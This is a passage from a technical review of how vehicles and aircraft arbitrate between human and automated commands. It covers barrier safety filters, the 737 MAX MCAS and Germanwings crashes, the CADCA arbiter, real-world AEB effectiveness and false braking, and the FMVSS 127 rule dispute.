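The barrier filter intervened 50% more often than the last-resort filter, yet its drivers felt more in control. This is the best evidence so far for correcting the driver's command instead of replacing it. It suggests that drivers mind the size and abruptness of an intervention more than the intervention itself. Both filters had the same information about danger, so the way they intervened most likely explains the difference in how drivers felt.

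Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter does not compromise agency or comfort compared with having no filter, but this is a stronger claim than their data support. The drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and groups of 25 to 29 people may be too small to establish a modest difference. Ratings of control also may not reflect actual control. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers who reacted more slowly to a failure tended to report more control.

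The researchers first chose *α* to suit their own taste, then had a driving program race for ten minutes at each of ten settings. A smaller *α* made the ride smoother but changed the program's commands more, as in the example of the wall. A value of 0.3 gave the best balance when they weighted input changes, jerk and smoothness of input equally, but a regulator or a nervous driver could reasonably weight them differently.

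Oh and colleagues list four limits. Their filter does not try to make the driver faster, and lap times did not differ significantly. It reacts only to immediate threats, so it does not prepare drivers for what comes next in a race. The arrows may have changed how people drove. Finally, drivers may come to depend on the filter, and the last session partly supports this concern. The study also counts the absence of jolts as comfort, but the simulator's seat did not move, so drivers could not feel any jolts.

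### Filters in real cars

Filters of this kind had already worked on physical vehicles. Leung and colleagues tested one on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car beside it. Correcting the planned path as little as possible gave a smoother drive than switching to an avoidance manoeuvre, with similar safety, but the filter corrected a computer's plan rather than a person's. In 2021 Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues used a filter to keep a miniature racing car on its track while a person drove it by joystick.

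Two projects in 2026 used full-size cars with human drivers. Dallas and colleagues built a filter for a driver lapping a tight oval with bends of 12 m radius. They trained it mainly on paths that only just stay on the road, since those define the edge of the safe set. The filter checks a command in about 3 milliseconds. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a professional driver was told to try to drive out of a marked corridor at up to 75 km/h and close to the limit of the tyres' grip. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session.

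The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time overall, 99% of the time near the edge of the safe set and 15% where the margin was largest. When it intervened close to the edge, it usually steered in the opposite direction to the driver, and the two directions matched only 12% to 37% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving because this driver was trying to crash. They do show that a barrier filter imposes a hard limit. It corrects gently while there is room, but by the edge of the safe set it replaces the driver's command as thoroughly as an Airbus does when the pilot commands a stall. Only haptic shared control, with its strength kept low, lets the driver overpower the correction.

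One car can also combine the two techniques. In a car with a mechanical steering column, a filter can change the angle of the front wheels only by turning the steering wheel, so the driver feels the correction as torque. A car with electronic steering can change the angle without moving the steering wheel.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main technical objection is that a safe set is safe only under the conditions its designers modelled, and grip is the clearest example. In simulations at a friction coefficient of 0.92, roughly that of dry tarmac, Sahin and colleagues' filter tolerated an error of 0.1 in the coefficient it assumed. With an error of 0.2, the car left the corridor in 40% of runs when the assumed value was too low and 43% when it was too high. An error of 0.3 raised this to about 90%.

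The filter intervenes too late when it assumes too much grip, but assuming too little does not reliably help, because commands suited to a slippery road can take the car out of the corridor on a grippy one. On a more slippery surface, overestimating grip was much worse than underestimating it. With a true grip value of 0.72, 73% of runs failed when the filter assumed 0.92, and 17% failed when it assumed 0.52.

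One reply is to give the filter the current grip. With the correct value, the same filter kept the simulated car inside at every grip tested between 0.4 and 2.0, while a version built only for 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6. But somebody has to supply that value, and a car cannot measure the grip of the road ahead. Sahin and colleagues also tried a version that plans for the worst grip within 10% of its estimate. It was as safe as the ordinary version and usually slightly slower, but they tested it only with the estimate centred on the true value. The 10% margin is also slightly less, at 0.92, than the error of 0.1 that the ordinary version already tolerated.

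The behaviour of other road users is harder to model than tyre grip. Leung and colleagues assume that the other driver will do the worst thing possible, so that their car always keeps an escape route. On an ordinary two-lane road, that assumption would almost never let a driver go past an oncoming car. Oh and colleagues rejected it because it would have ruled out racing side by side. They treated the other car as part of the surroundings, and accept that they therefore cannot guarantee that the cars won't collide. Their filter significantly reduced every kind of failure except collisions.

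What the filter prevents also depends on how its designers define harm. The limit on the professional driver's car applied only to its centre of gravity, so the car could have had two wheels outside the corridor, or been about to roll over, without breaching it. At the level crossing described earlier, a filter that counts the lowered barrier as an obstacle will smoothly make the smallest correction that keeps the driver from getting through.

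Approximation weakens the guarantee further. Oh and colleagues first let their filter search every possible command for a safe one near the driver's, but the results were unsatisfactory because the neural network sometimes evaluated commands incorrectly. They then restricted the search to blends of the driver's command and the fallback action, which worked much better. Other engineers check learned filters statistically, or pair them with a simpler backup controller whose behaviour they can verify.

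Faulty assistance can also shift the safety limits meant to constrain it if the software calculates those limits from a path the assistance has already altered. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) proposes calculating them from the path the machine would have followed without assistance, and restricting how far the actual path may depart from it. So far this has only worked with a simulated pilot.

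None of these replies restores an unconditional guarantee, but AEB does not have one either. A filter's assumptions are at least explicit, so an engineer can test what happens when each one fails.

### Mistakes that drivers do not notice

The objection about learning is that a smooth correction may hide drivers' mistakes from them. A driver who takes a bend too fast and feels the car slow slightly may conclude that the speed was fine. That belief is dangerous if the filter is off or estimates the grip wrongly next time. Simulator drivers went faster with shared steering, which is consistent with this objection. So is the research de Winter cites, in which physical guidance did not help people learn movements and sometimes hampered them.

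The last session of the racing study offers a little direct evidence. With the filters off, both groups that had used one drove slower than they had with it, while the drivers who had never used one kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, and slower laps could also mean more careful driving. If the effect is real, smoothness is probably not the cause, because the group with the last-resort filter slowed down too. That filter's abrupt interventions were obvious, but they do not seem to have taught drivers any more than the smooth filter's corrections did.

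Designers can make corrections noticeable without making them violent. The racing study showed corrections with arrows on a screen, while torque on the steering wheel can signal them without drawing the driver's eyes from the road. Oh and colleagues suggest adding a layer that coaches the driver before the filter has to act, for instance by prompting earlier braking. De Winter and colleagues describe a remedy for speeding in which the guidance on the wheel fades as the car goes above a set speed. In the simulator this stopped drivers from going faster, but it also means the car gives less help at the speeds where a mistake does most damage.

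## The view that priority should be decided case by case

A safety filter lets the driver act freely until the vehicle reaches a limit that engineers set in advance, and then it takes over. Chen and Shin prefer run-time arbitration because they argue that any fixed order of priority will fail in some situations, whether it favours the human or the machine. Their argument starts from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the machine's commands were dangerous, and Germanwings flight 9525, in which the pilot's were.

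### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model had and mounted them higher and further forward. According to FAA (2020), a review by the US aviation regulator, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft neared a stall or manoeuvred hard. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

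On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read 21 degrees higher than the other. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, concludes that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. MCAS reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The pilots could stop MCAS and raise the nose again with the trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and because the false reading persisted, it started again five seconds after they let go.

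KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations in one stretch of just over five minutes, and the crew countered each one. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, who pressed the switches too briefly. Within about a minute the stabiliser had moved roughly 5 degrees towards nose-down, and the first officer could not hold the nose up even by pulling with a force of 103 pounds (47 kg). All 189 people on board died.

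The crew could have recovered by holding the switches long enough to undo each activation completely, by no longer using them so that MCAS did not reset, or by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor and turning a wheel by hand. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They took 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem, cut the power after 12 activations, and landed safely. Neither crew's manual mentioned MCAS, because Boeing had left it out with the FAA's agreement. On flight 610, false stall and airspeed warnings made the fault harder to recognise. The software was not the only cause, as *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT named nine contributing factors.

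Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the transport minister's summary, quoted in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022), the left sensor failed just after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots had learned of MCAS by then, and this crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS activated again. Ethiopia's final report blamed Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). French investigators criticised the report, as did NTSB (2023), which said it paid too little attention to human performance.

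Boeing changed MCAS before the aircraft returned to service:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Again after each use of the trim switches, while the reading stays high | Once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Strength | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time, with no limit on the total | Stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
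| Alert when the sensors disagree | Only on aircraft with an optional display | On all aircraft |

The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and let it fly into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The Airbus hard limits did not prevent the crash because a steady descent does not exceed any of them, and the ground-proximity system could only warn. A rule that the pilot always has priority fails in such a case.

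The crash is weaker evidence for arbitration. An arbiter chooses between commands, and on this flight there was only one, because the autopilot was carrying out the co-pilot's instruction. To prevent the crash, a second system would have had to recognise the mountain and command a climb. A system like the fighters' Auto GCAS could do that under a fixed rule, provided the pilot could not override it. The disasters therefore rule out always giving priority to the machine or always giving it to the pilot, but they do not rule out a fixed rule with conditions, such as the one Atkins proposes.

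### How CADCA chooses a command

Chen and Shin call their arbiter CADCA (Context-Aware Detection and resolution of Control Anomalies). It is a separate program that receives the driver's command and the automated system's command and passes one of them to the car's actuators. Chen and Shin assume that any of its data may be wrong because of a fault or deliberate falsification. Besides the car's own sensors, CADCA can use radio messages in which nearby cars report their position, speed, acceleration and heading. It works in four steps.

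1. Cross-check the data. CADCA sorts the data into small, overlapping groups whose members must agree under the laws of motion. Suppose another car reports a speed of 20 m/s, but the positions it reports 0.1 s apart are only 1 m apart, which implies 10 m/s. At least one of those items is wrong. If the radar's distance reading fits the reported positions, the error is probably in the speed.
2. Build possible pictures of the situation. Several explanations may fit the same conflict, and a search through all of them would take too long, so CADCA uses shortcuts. One looks for the explanation with the fewest false items and another for the one with the fewest faulty vehicles. Others assume that the car's own data are sound, that only they are wrong, or that the car and its neighbours are both at fault. For each explanation, CADCA replaces the suspect data with values calculated from the rest,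 or with the last values it accepted as correct.
3. Assess the risk. CADCA projects the result of each command in each picture and calculates the TTC. A command counts as unsafe if the TTC is 4.5 s or less. The limit is longer if the car would need more time to avoid the collision by changing speed.
4. Choose. If neither command is unsafe in any picture, CADCA carries out the driver's. If only one is unsafe in any picture, it carries out the other. If both are, it takes the command with the longer TTC in the most likely picture. It judges likelihood from a record of which vehicles' data have looked wrong before, with more weight on recent errors.

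In the earlier example, a driver is about to steer round a car that is turning off the road. Until the driver steers, the projected path runs into that car, so CADCA carries out the machine's braking command. If a lorry is close behind, braking may also be unsafe, and CADCA picks the command whose collision is further off. Once the driver steers towards a free lane, the projected path is clear and CADCA carries out the driver's command. CADCA could then return control without a kick-down or other special signal, but it has no more information than AEB about what the driver will do next.

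The limit of 4.5 s is long for a conflict with a driver. In Liu and colleagues' data, half the drivers at 36 km/h had not braked at 2.2 s. An automated system that brakes early would often override a driver who habitually brakes late, even when the driver had the situation under control.

### What the tests covered

Chen and Shin used a simulator because they considered tests on a production car too dangerous. They ran more than 15,700 cases, each with a different combination of vehicle positions, manoeuvres, commands and data errors. In each case, one to five other vehicles were nearby, and at least one of the two commands would lead to a collision. The success rate is the share of dangerous commands that CADCA blocked in time to prevent a collision. The four scenarios match the types that made up almost 99% of US collisions between moving vehicles in 2021.

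| Scenario | One kind of data false | Another car's messages false but consistent with each other | False messages and degraded sensors on the car itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | Over 98% | Over 92% | 90–98% |
| Unsafe lane change | About 93% or more | 42–64% | 50–94% |
| Collision from the side | Over 98% | Over 92% | 95–100% |
| Intersection | Over 98% | 42–64% | 100% |

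The 98% success rate that Chen and Shin emphasise is for rear-end collisions. CADCA did much worse in lane changes and at intersections when another car sent false but consistent messages, because nothing in the messages revealed what that car was really doing. Its success rate in those cases was still more than 40 percentage points above that of an earlier program that combines sensor readings with messages from other cars.

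Oddly, success at intersections rose to 100% when the car's own sensors were also unreliable. The columns probably cover different cases, and some groups look small. In the results underlying the last column, every lane-change rate is a multiple of one eighteenth, so each may be based on as few as 18 cases.

CADCA blocked no safe commands when only one kind of data was false. With the poorest sensors, it blocked 10.5% of the safe commands in the side-collision scenario. These rates do not measure how often it would interfere in ordinary traffic, because every test contained a dangerous command.

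The vehicle commands in the tests were also gentle, never exceeding 2 m/s², a quarter of the braking in the earlier examples. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h must start braking at a TTC of 5.6 s to stop short of a stationary obstacle. The results therefore apply more to choosing between early, mild commands than to emergency braking. CADCA took about 33 milliseconds on a 2016 laptop to deal with 50 vehicles, so calculation speed is not a serious problem.

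### Choosing by expected outcome

CADCA compares commands without considering whether the driver is alert. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, instead choose who should drive. Their program is for cars that can drive themselves in some conditions. It forecasts the road over the next few seconds and estimates the driver's alertness from signs such as blinking. It then calculates the expected utility of each driving mode:

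expected utility of a mode = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value)

Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a program that, when danger lies ahead, asks the human to drive only if manual driving has the higher expected utility. They simulated a single-lane road with rocks and puddles. The scoring deducted 100 points for a collision and 10 for a skid, and gave small rewards for higher speed and time in automated mode. All the crashes in the simulation happened while a distracted human was driving.

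That result is largely due to the set-up. The simulated automation detected every rock three cells ahead, never moved more than three cells at a time and reacted at once, so it could hardly hit one. After a warning, the program would also hand control to a driver it rated as up to 90% likely to be distracted. Crashes and skids fell substantially in another run, in which the researchers made handovers rarer and let the machine take control back at a 50% probability of distraction instead of 75%. The safety of such a program depends heavily on thresholds that people have to choose.

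An expected-utility rule and CADCA can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Suppose the driver wants to hold speed, the machine commands braking, and conflicting data leave a 1% chance that a stationary car is ahead. At the earlier 50-to-1 ratio of harm, braking is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 2%, so the expected-utility rule lets the driver continue. If CADCA includes the stationary car in one of its pictures, it brakes, because it chooses a command that is safe in every picture over one that is unsafe in any of them. CADCA also treats needless braking as harmless unless it leads to a collision. CADCA's advantage is that it does not need an exact probability for each picture, which engineers would struggle to supply when the data are suspect.

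### When the arbiter is wrong

An arbiter is an added component that every command must pass through, so a fault in it can defeat both the driver and the machine. Chen and Shin suggest shielding CADCA from outside communications, checking that nobody has altered its memory, and pairing it with a simpler, more dependable program. These measures protect against tampering and some faults, but they don't prevent intact software from producing a wrong decision.

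Under the UN rules, a driver whose car brakes for a phantom obstacle can interrupt the braking by pressing the accelerator to the floor. With CADCA, the software assesses that command too and may reject it because of the same phantom obstacle, which would conflict with the requirement that the driver be able to interrupt automatic braking. A carmaker could connect the brake pedal so that it bypasses the arbiter, which would guarantee that the driver can stop the car but would not help a driver who needs to accelerate off a level crossing.

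A fixed rule can also be right more often than an arbiter. Let *q* be the share of conflicts in which the human is right, and suppose that in the rest the machine is right. Always obeying the human gives the right result in a share *q* of conflicts, and always obeying the machine in 1 − *q*. If all mistakes are equally harmful, an arbiter that is right in a share *r* of conflicts is worth having only when:

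*r* > max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

An arbiter that is right in 98% of conflicts is a great improvement if the human is right in 70% of them, but it makes matters worse if the human is right in 99%. Chen and Shin's tests don't show how often the human or the arbiter would be right in real traffic, because Chen and Shin chose how often each side would be wrong.

### A priority that drivers cannot learn

Arbitration is also less predictable than Billings wanted automation to be. Drivers can learn a fixed rule, for example that flooring the accelerator ends automatic braking. With run-time arbitration, the same press may end the braking one day and not the next because of data the driver cannot see, and most drivers would discover this in an emergency.

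The 737 MAX supports this objection as well as Chen and Shin's case. They describe MCAS as having priority over the pilots, but the pilots could override it at any time with the trim switches. Pulling back the control column on a 737 normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling. Whether pulling the column worked therefore depended on software that the manual did not mention. The crew who survived the fault took nearly four minutes to find a way round it, while a driver would have only seconds to respond.

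Arbitration leaves the driver in charge whenever both commands look safe, so refusals might be rare. People also accept anti-lock brakes without understanding them, although these respond to a hard press in much the same way every time. A light or sound could tell drivers when the arbiter has rejected their command, but they would have to understand it within a second or so. CADCA's tests used simulated commands, so they give no evidence on how people would react.

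### Whether the redesign defeated the purpose of MCAS

Chen and Shin argue that Boeing's redesign defeats the original purpose of MCAS, which they take to be automating control and preventing human error. The FAA and KNKT describe a narrower purpose, which was to give the control column the required feel and reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack. The redesigned MCAS still does this, activating once each time the angle becomes high. Because MCAS pushes the nose down in response to a high angle of attack, even the original version could not have stopped a pilot from descending into a mountain.

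The redesign is better understood as a sensible limit. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that MCAS needed little change to make a false activation harmless, and that pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The FAA's tests support the second point, because the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS. Boeing can therefore let MCAS shut down when the sensors disagree. Boeing's *737 Updates* also states that the pilot will always be able to counteract any MCAS input with the column alone.

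Carmakers can use the same remedy for AEB, because a driver can still drive the car normally after its AEB shuts down. The drawback is that AEB will not intervene if an emergency arises while the sensors disagree. Chen and Shin are right, though, that the redesign does not address the Germanwings case. The case for arbitration is stronger where shutting the machine down is itself dangerous, for example when a car is steering itself and its driver has fallen asleep.

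## How often interventions help and how often they misfire

Chen and Shin wrote their own test cases, so they could set how often the driver and the machine would be wrong. On real roads, researchers have to measure those error rates. They have good estimates of how many crashes automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents, but NHTSA concedes that there is too little data to say how often AEB brakes unnecessarily.

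### Crashes that AEB prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and carmakers formed in 2018. The carmakers list the equipment each vehicle had when it left the factory, and the non-profit MITRE matches these lists with police crash reports. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, model years 2015 to 2023, and crashes in 16 US states between 2016 and 2023.

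Comparing the crash totals of cars with and without AEB would be misleading, since cars with AEB are usually newer and their owners may drive differently. PARTS therefore also counts control crashes, which AEB should not affect, to gauge how much risk each group of cars meets on the road. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

reduction = 1 − (*F*₁/*C*₁) / (*F*₀/*C*₀)

Here *F* is the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead and *C* is the number of control crashes, for cars with AEB (1) and without it (0). If cars without AEB had 100 front-to-rear crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB had 51, the reduction would be 49%. PARTS also accounts for differences in drivers, vehicles and surroundings.

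| System | Crash type | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (crashes with at least a possible injury) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
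| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

AEB has also improved, with older versions reducing all front-to-rear crashes by 44% and newer ones by 53%. The study records whether a car had AEB, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Any drivers who had switched it off would lower the estimate, so AEB that is on probably prevents somewhat more than 49% of these crashes.

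Two studies that did not use control crashes found similar reductions in front-to-rear crashes, so a flaw in the choice of control crashes could not have produced their results. NHTSA's *PARTS* web page reports a study that used each vehicle's mileage and found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the control-crash method. FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* describes an IIHS study that counted crashes per registered vehicle in 25 states and found that AEB cut the rate of pickups running into other vehicles by 43%.

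All these studies count cars that run into another car. When a false intervention causes a crash, the car with AEB is usually the one hit, so the crash does not count against AEB. The 49% therefore measures the benefit without subtracting the harm from false interventions. Researchers could estimate part of that harm by comparing how often cars with and without AEB are hit from behind, though some of the difference would come from correct emergency stops.

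### Where AEB helps less

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that, across 495,253 front-to-rear crashes, cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of those involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. This can happen even if AEB reduces crashes on icy roads, as long as it reduces them less than on dry roads. Suppose two equal groups of cars would each have 100 crashes on dry roads and 100 on ice without AEB. If one group is fitted with AEB that prevents 50% of its dry crashes but only 30% of its icy ones, that group will account for a third of the remaining dry crashes and 41% of the remaining icy ones.

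The results for curves and ice are consistent with the engineering described earlier. A car that projects its path as a straight line can misjudge what lies round a bend, and one that cannot measure the grip ahead may brake too late on ice. However, PARTS did not measure effectiveness directly, and the result for older drivers may reflect how they drive or which cars they buy.

Estimates for pedestrians vary much more. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian AEB, about three times the reduction PARTS found. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may detect less well, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. IIHS found no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

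Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark, at least on a test track. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the cars AAA tested avoided the pedestrian dummy at night in 60% of cases in 2025, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing helped some cars detect the dummy but made others miss it completely, which is worrying because roadside workers wear such clothing to be seen.

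Automatic braking is also less effective at higher speeds. In tests for AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), three of four cars avoided a dummy car at 45 mph (72 km/h), but none of those three did at 55 mph (89 km/h), which requires about 50% more braking distance. Carmakers have been improving this too. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h cited by NHTSA, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024.

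The near-universal fitting of AEB that IIHS reported in December 2026 is weak evidence of how well it works at such speeds. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles, but the systems had to pass only a modest test. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two runs, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current cars do far better. Near-universal fitting also makes future research harder, because few new cars will soon be without AEB. Researchers will have to compare better systems with worse ones, which requires more detail than whether a car has AEB.

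### Complaints, investigations and recalls

Most of the public evidence on false interventions comes from drivers' complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened two investigations of unexpected braking. One covered about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, about which the agency had received 278 complaints, six of them alleging a collision with minor injuries. The other covered about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, with 354 complaints and no reported crashes.

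Carmakers have also recalled cars for false braking. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3s in 2019, and Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 after a software update.

The Teslas drew about five times as many complaints per car as the Hondas, but they may not have braked falsely five times as often. The Tesla complaints had arrived within nine months, while the Hondas had been on the road for several years. The Tesla investigation also concerned braking while driver assistance was controlling the car's speed, a different function from AEB. Press coverage can prompt more owners to complain, and some drivers may report an intervention as false because they never saw the danger.

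The number of complaints is the product of four things:

complaints = cars × distance per car × false interventions per km × share that drivers report

A regulator knows the number of cars and can estimate how far they have travelled, but it can't calculate the rate of false interventions from drivers' reports without knowing what share of them drivers report. Suppose the 1.7 million Hondas had travelled 60,000 km each, a total of about 100 billion km. If drivers had reported every false intervention, there would have been one per 370 million km, which is a negligible rate. If they had reported only one in 1,000, there would have been one per 370,000 km, somewhat more often than in the invented fleet described earlier. At that rate, about one car in six would have braked falsely at some point, assuming no car did so twice.

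European figures have the same problem. According to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), France told a UN working party in September 2025 that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. France wanted changes to the AEB rules, citing a fatal crash in Paris and press reports of false braking. OICA, which represents carmakers, answered that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. It added that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause. The working party agreed to hold a workshop in January 2026 on the available data.

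Hundreds of reports are a good reason to investigate, because they show that the fault occurs outside the laboratory and frightens people, but we cannot tell from them whether a car that intervenes earlier would do more harm than good.

### Deciding whether an intervention was false

Even a carmaker with a recording of every intervention would have to decide which ones were false without knowing what would have happened if the car had not braked. A pedestrian who stopped at the kerb may have intended to stop all along, or may have stopped because the car was behaving strangely.

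Human reviewers can judge an intervention from a recording, but they often disagree. A scene that looks dangerous for another reason can also mislead them when the software brakes for an object that does not exist. Betschinske and Peters propose a three-step rule that checks the software's prediction instead.

1. Take the recorded movements of the other road user for the few seconds after the software predicted a collision.
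2. Move the car along the path it actually took, but keep its acceleration constant from the moment of the prediction. This removes any later braking by the driver or the system.
3. Check whether the two would have touched. If so, the prediction was true and the intervention was right. If not, the intervention was false.

For example, a car approaches a roundabout at 36 km/h (10 m/s), and the software predicts that it will hit another car 15 m ahead in 1.5 s. The driver brakes. The recording shows that the other car cleared the spot after 1.2 s, so there would have been no collision even without braking, and the rule classifies the intervention as false. If the other car had stayed there until 1.8 s, the rule would have classified the intervention as right.

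Betschinske and Peters's simple AEB program produced 358 braking events in the drone recordings. They dropped 108 because one of the road users left the drone's view too soon, and 46 because of possible errors in the data. That left the 204 events mentioned earlier, of which the rule classified 36 as right and 168 as false. Two of the three human reviewers agreed more closely with the rule than with each other, but the third did not, and chose answers in the middle of the scale more often.

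The disagreements were mostly about close calls. At least one reviewer disagreed with or was neutral about 21 of the 36 events classified as right under the rule. In 18 of those, a change in acceleration of much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision, so easing off the pedal would have been enough. Reviewers questioned only 15 of the 168 events classified as false, and in all 15 the car had passed close to someone. Under this rule, an intervention is false even when the driver misses a cyclist by only 20 cm and may be glad that the car braked.

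Betschinske and Peters deliberately made the rule strict, so that it would err by classifying correct interventions as false. That suits a safety check, but it makes the result closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The rule also assumes that other road users would have moved in the same way if the car had not braked. This assumption is most reliable on motorways and least reliable at intersections, where people watch each other and adjust. Most of the events happened at intersections. If a cyclist went ahead because the car was slowing, the rule would record a collision that the cyclist might have avoided by waiting.

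Carmakers could still use the rule to compare two versions of their software on the same recordings, since it would treat both alike. They would need cars that save the software's predictions and keep tracking the other road user afterwards.

### The dispute over avoiding all contact

The lack of a reliable count matters most in the dispute over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, the US rule that requires cars to avoid touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy in track tests. In 2024 carmakers asked NHTSA to relax this requirement, arguing that it would cause more false interventions and rear-end crashes. Drivers would also find it hard to avoid the extra interventions, because the rule bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB).

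The Alliance for Automotive Innovation submitted a simulation of one test, in which a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstruction. To avoid contact, the car had to respond within 0.35 s. The Alliance argued that a human driver following the car could not react that fast and would probably run into it. Toyota argued that engineers can improve how a system handles curves and parked cars but cannot design it to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course after the car has started to brake.

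NHTSA called these arguments largely speculative, because no carmaker had supplied data on how many more false interventions to expect. In its own analysis, it assumed the rate would stay the same as in current cars. It acknowledged that a higher rate would reduce the rule's benefits, but it estimated those benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to cancel them. It also expected well-designed systems to avoid false interventions, for instance by using more than one kind of sensor and updating their predictions as the car gets closer.

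To limit false interventions, NHTSA relies on its power to order recalls and on two track tests, the steel-plate test and one in which the car passes between two parked cars. It accepts that these tests are far from comprehensive, but argues that false interventions vary so much that investigators should examine them case by case.

The Alliance considered it unfair to impose a standard that causes false interventions and then recall cars for them. It compared this to early airbags, which inflated with enough force to injure people until regulators changed the standard. NHTSA replied that those airbags needed that force to meet the standard, whereas a false intervention is an engineering failure. It considered airbags with rupturing inflators a better comparison.

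### What each side has shown

The 0.35 s case shows that a car may have to decide on very little evidence. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would record about ten in that time, and the brakes need part of that time to build pressure. But the simulation doesn't show how often such a decision would be wrong. The argument about the driver behind is also weaker than it looks, because that driver would face the same problem if the driver in front saw the pedestrian and braked hard.

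AEB in the car behind would reduce the danger of a false intervention. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* combines 35 studies of such cameras with crash reports from 19 states. Drivers sometimes brake suddenly to avoid a camera fine, and AEB made the following car less likely to hit them. A false intervention puts the car behind in much the same situation. Each false intervention should therefore do less harm on average as older cars leave the road, although a following car's AEB can also fail at high speed.

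Toyota's argument about prediction is the carmakers' best, and evidence published after their petitions supports it. Betschinske and Peters's program produced 250 events with complete recordings, of which 210 came from its early trigger for partial braking and 40 from its late trigger for full braking. At intersections the program triggered about once every 3.6 km even though its sensing was nearly perfect, so extra sensors would not have helped. These results also weaken NHTSA's reply about airbags. If braking earlier makes some wrong predictions unavoidable, false interventions are partly a consequence of the standard, even if careful engineering can reduce their number.

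However, a car can pass the US tests without braking early at every speed. Braking can begin much later at 30 km/h than at 80 km/h, so a carmaker could set the car to brake late at slow city intersections, where most of the simulated errors occurred, and early on faster roads. The program never intervened on the main highway recordings, but Betschinske and Peters attribute this to smooth traffic with few dangerous situations. The recordings provide little evidence about fast rural junctions, where a car needs to brake early and other drivers are still hard to predict.

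NHTSA's case for the rule as a whole is strong. If the benefits are 17 times the costs, extra false interventions would have to cancel out about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile. But carmakers were asking for a weaker rule, so the relevant comparison is between the benefit the stricter rule adds over the weaker one and the extra false interventions that come with it.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that, for pedestrians, this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death each year. The loss would be worth $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB. An increase in false interventions could plausibly outweigh a share this small, and NHTSA's factor of 17 does not account for that possibility.

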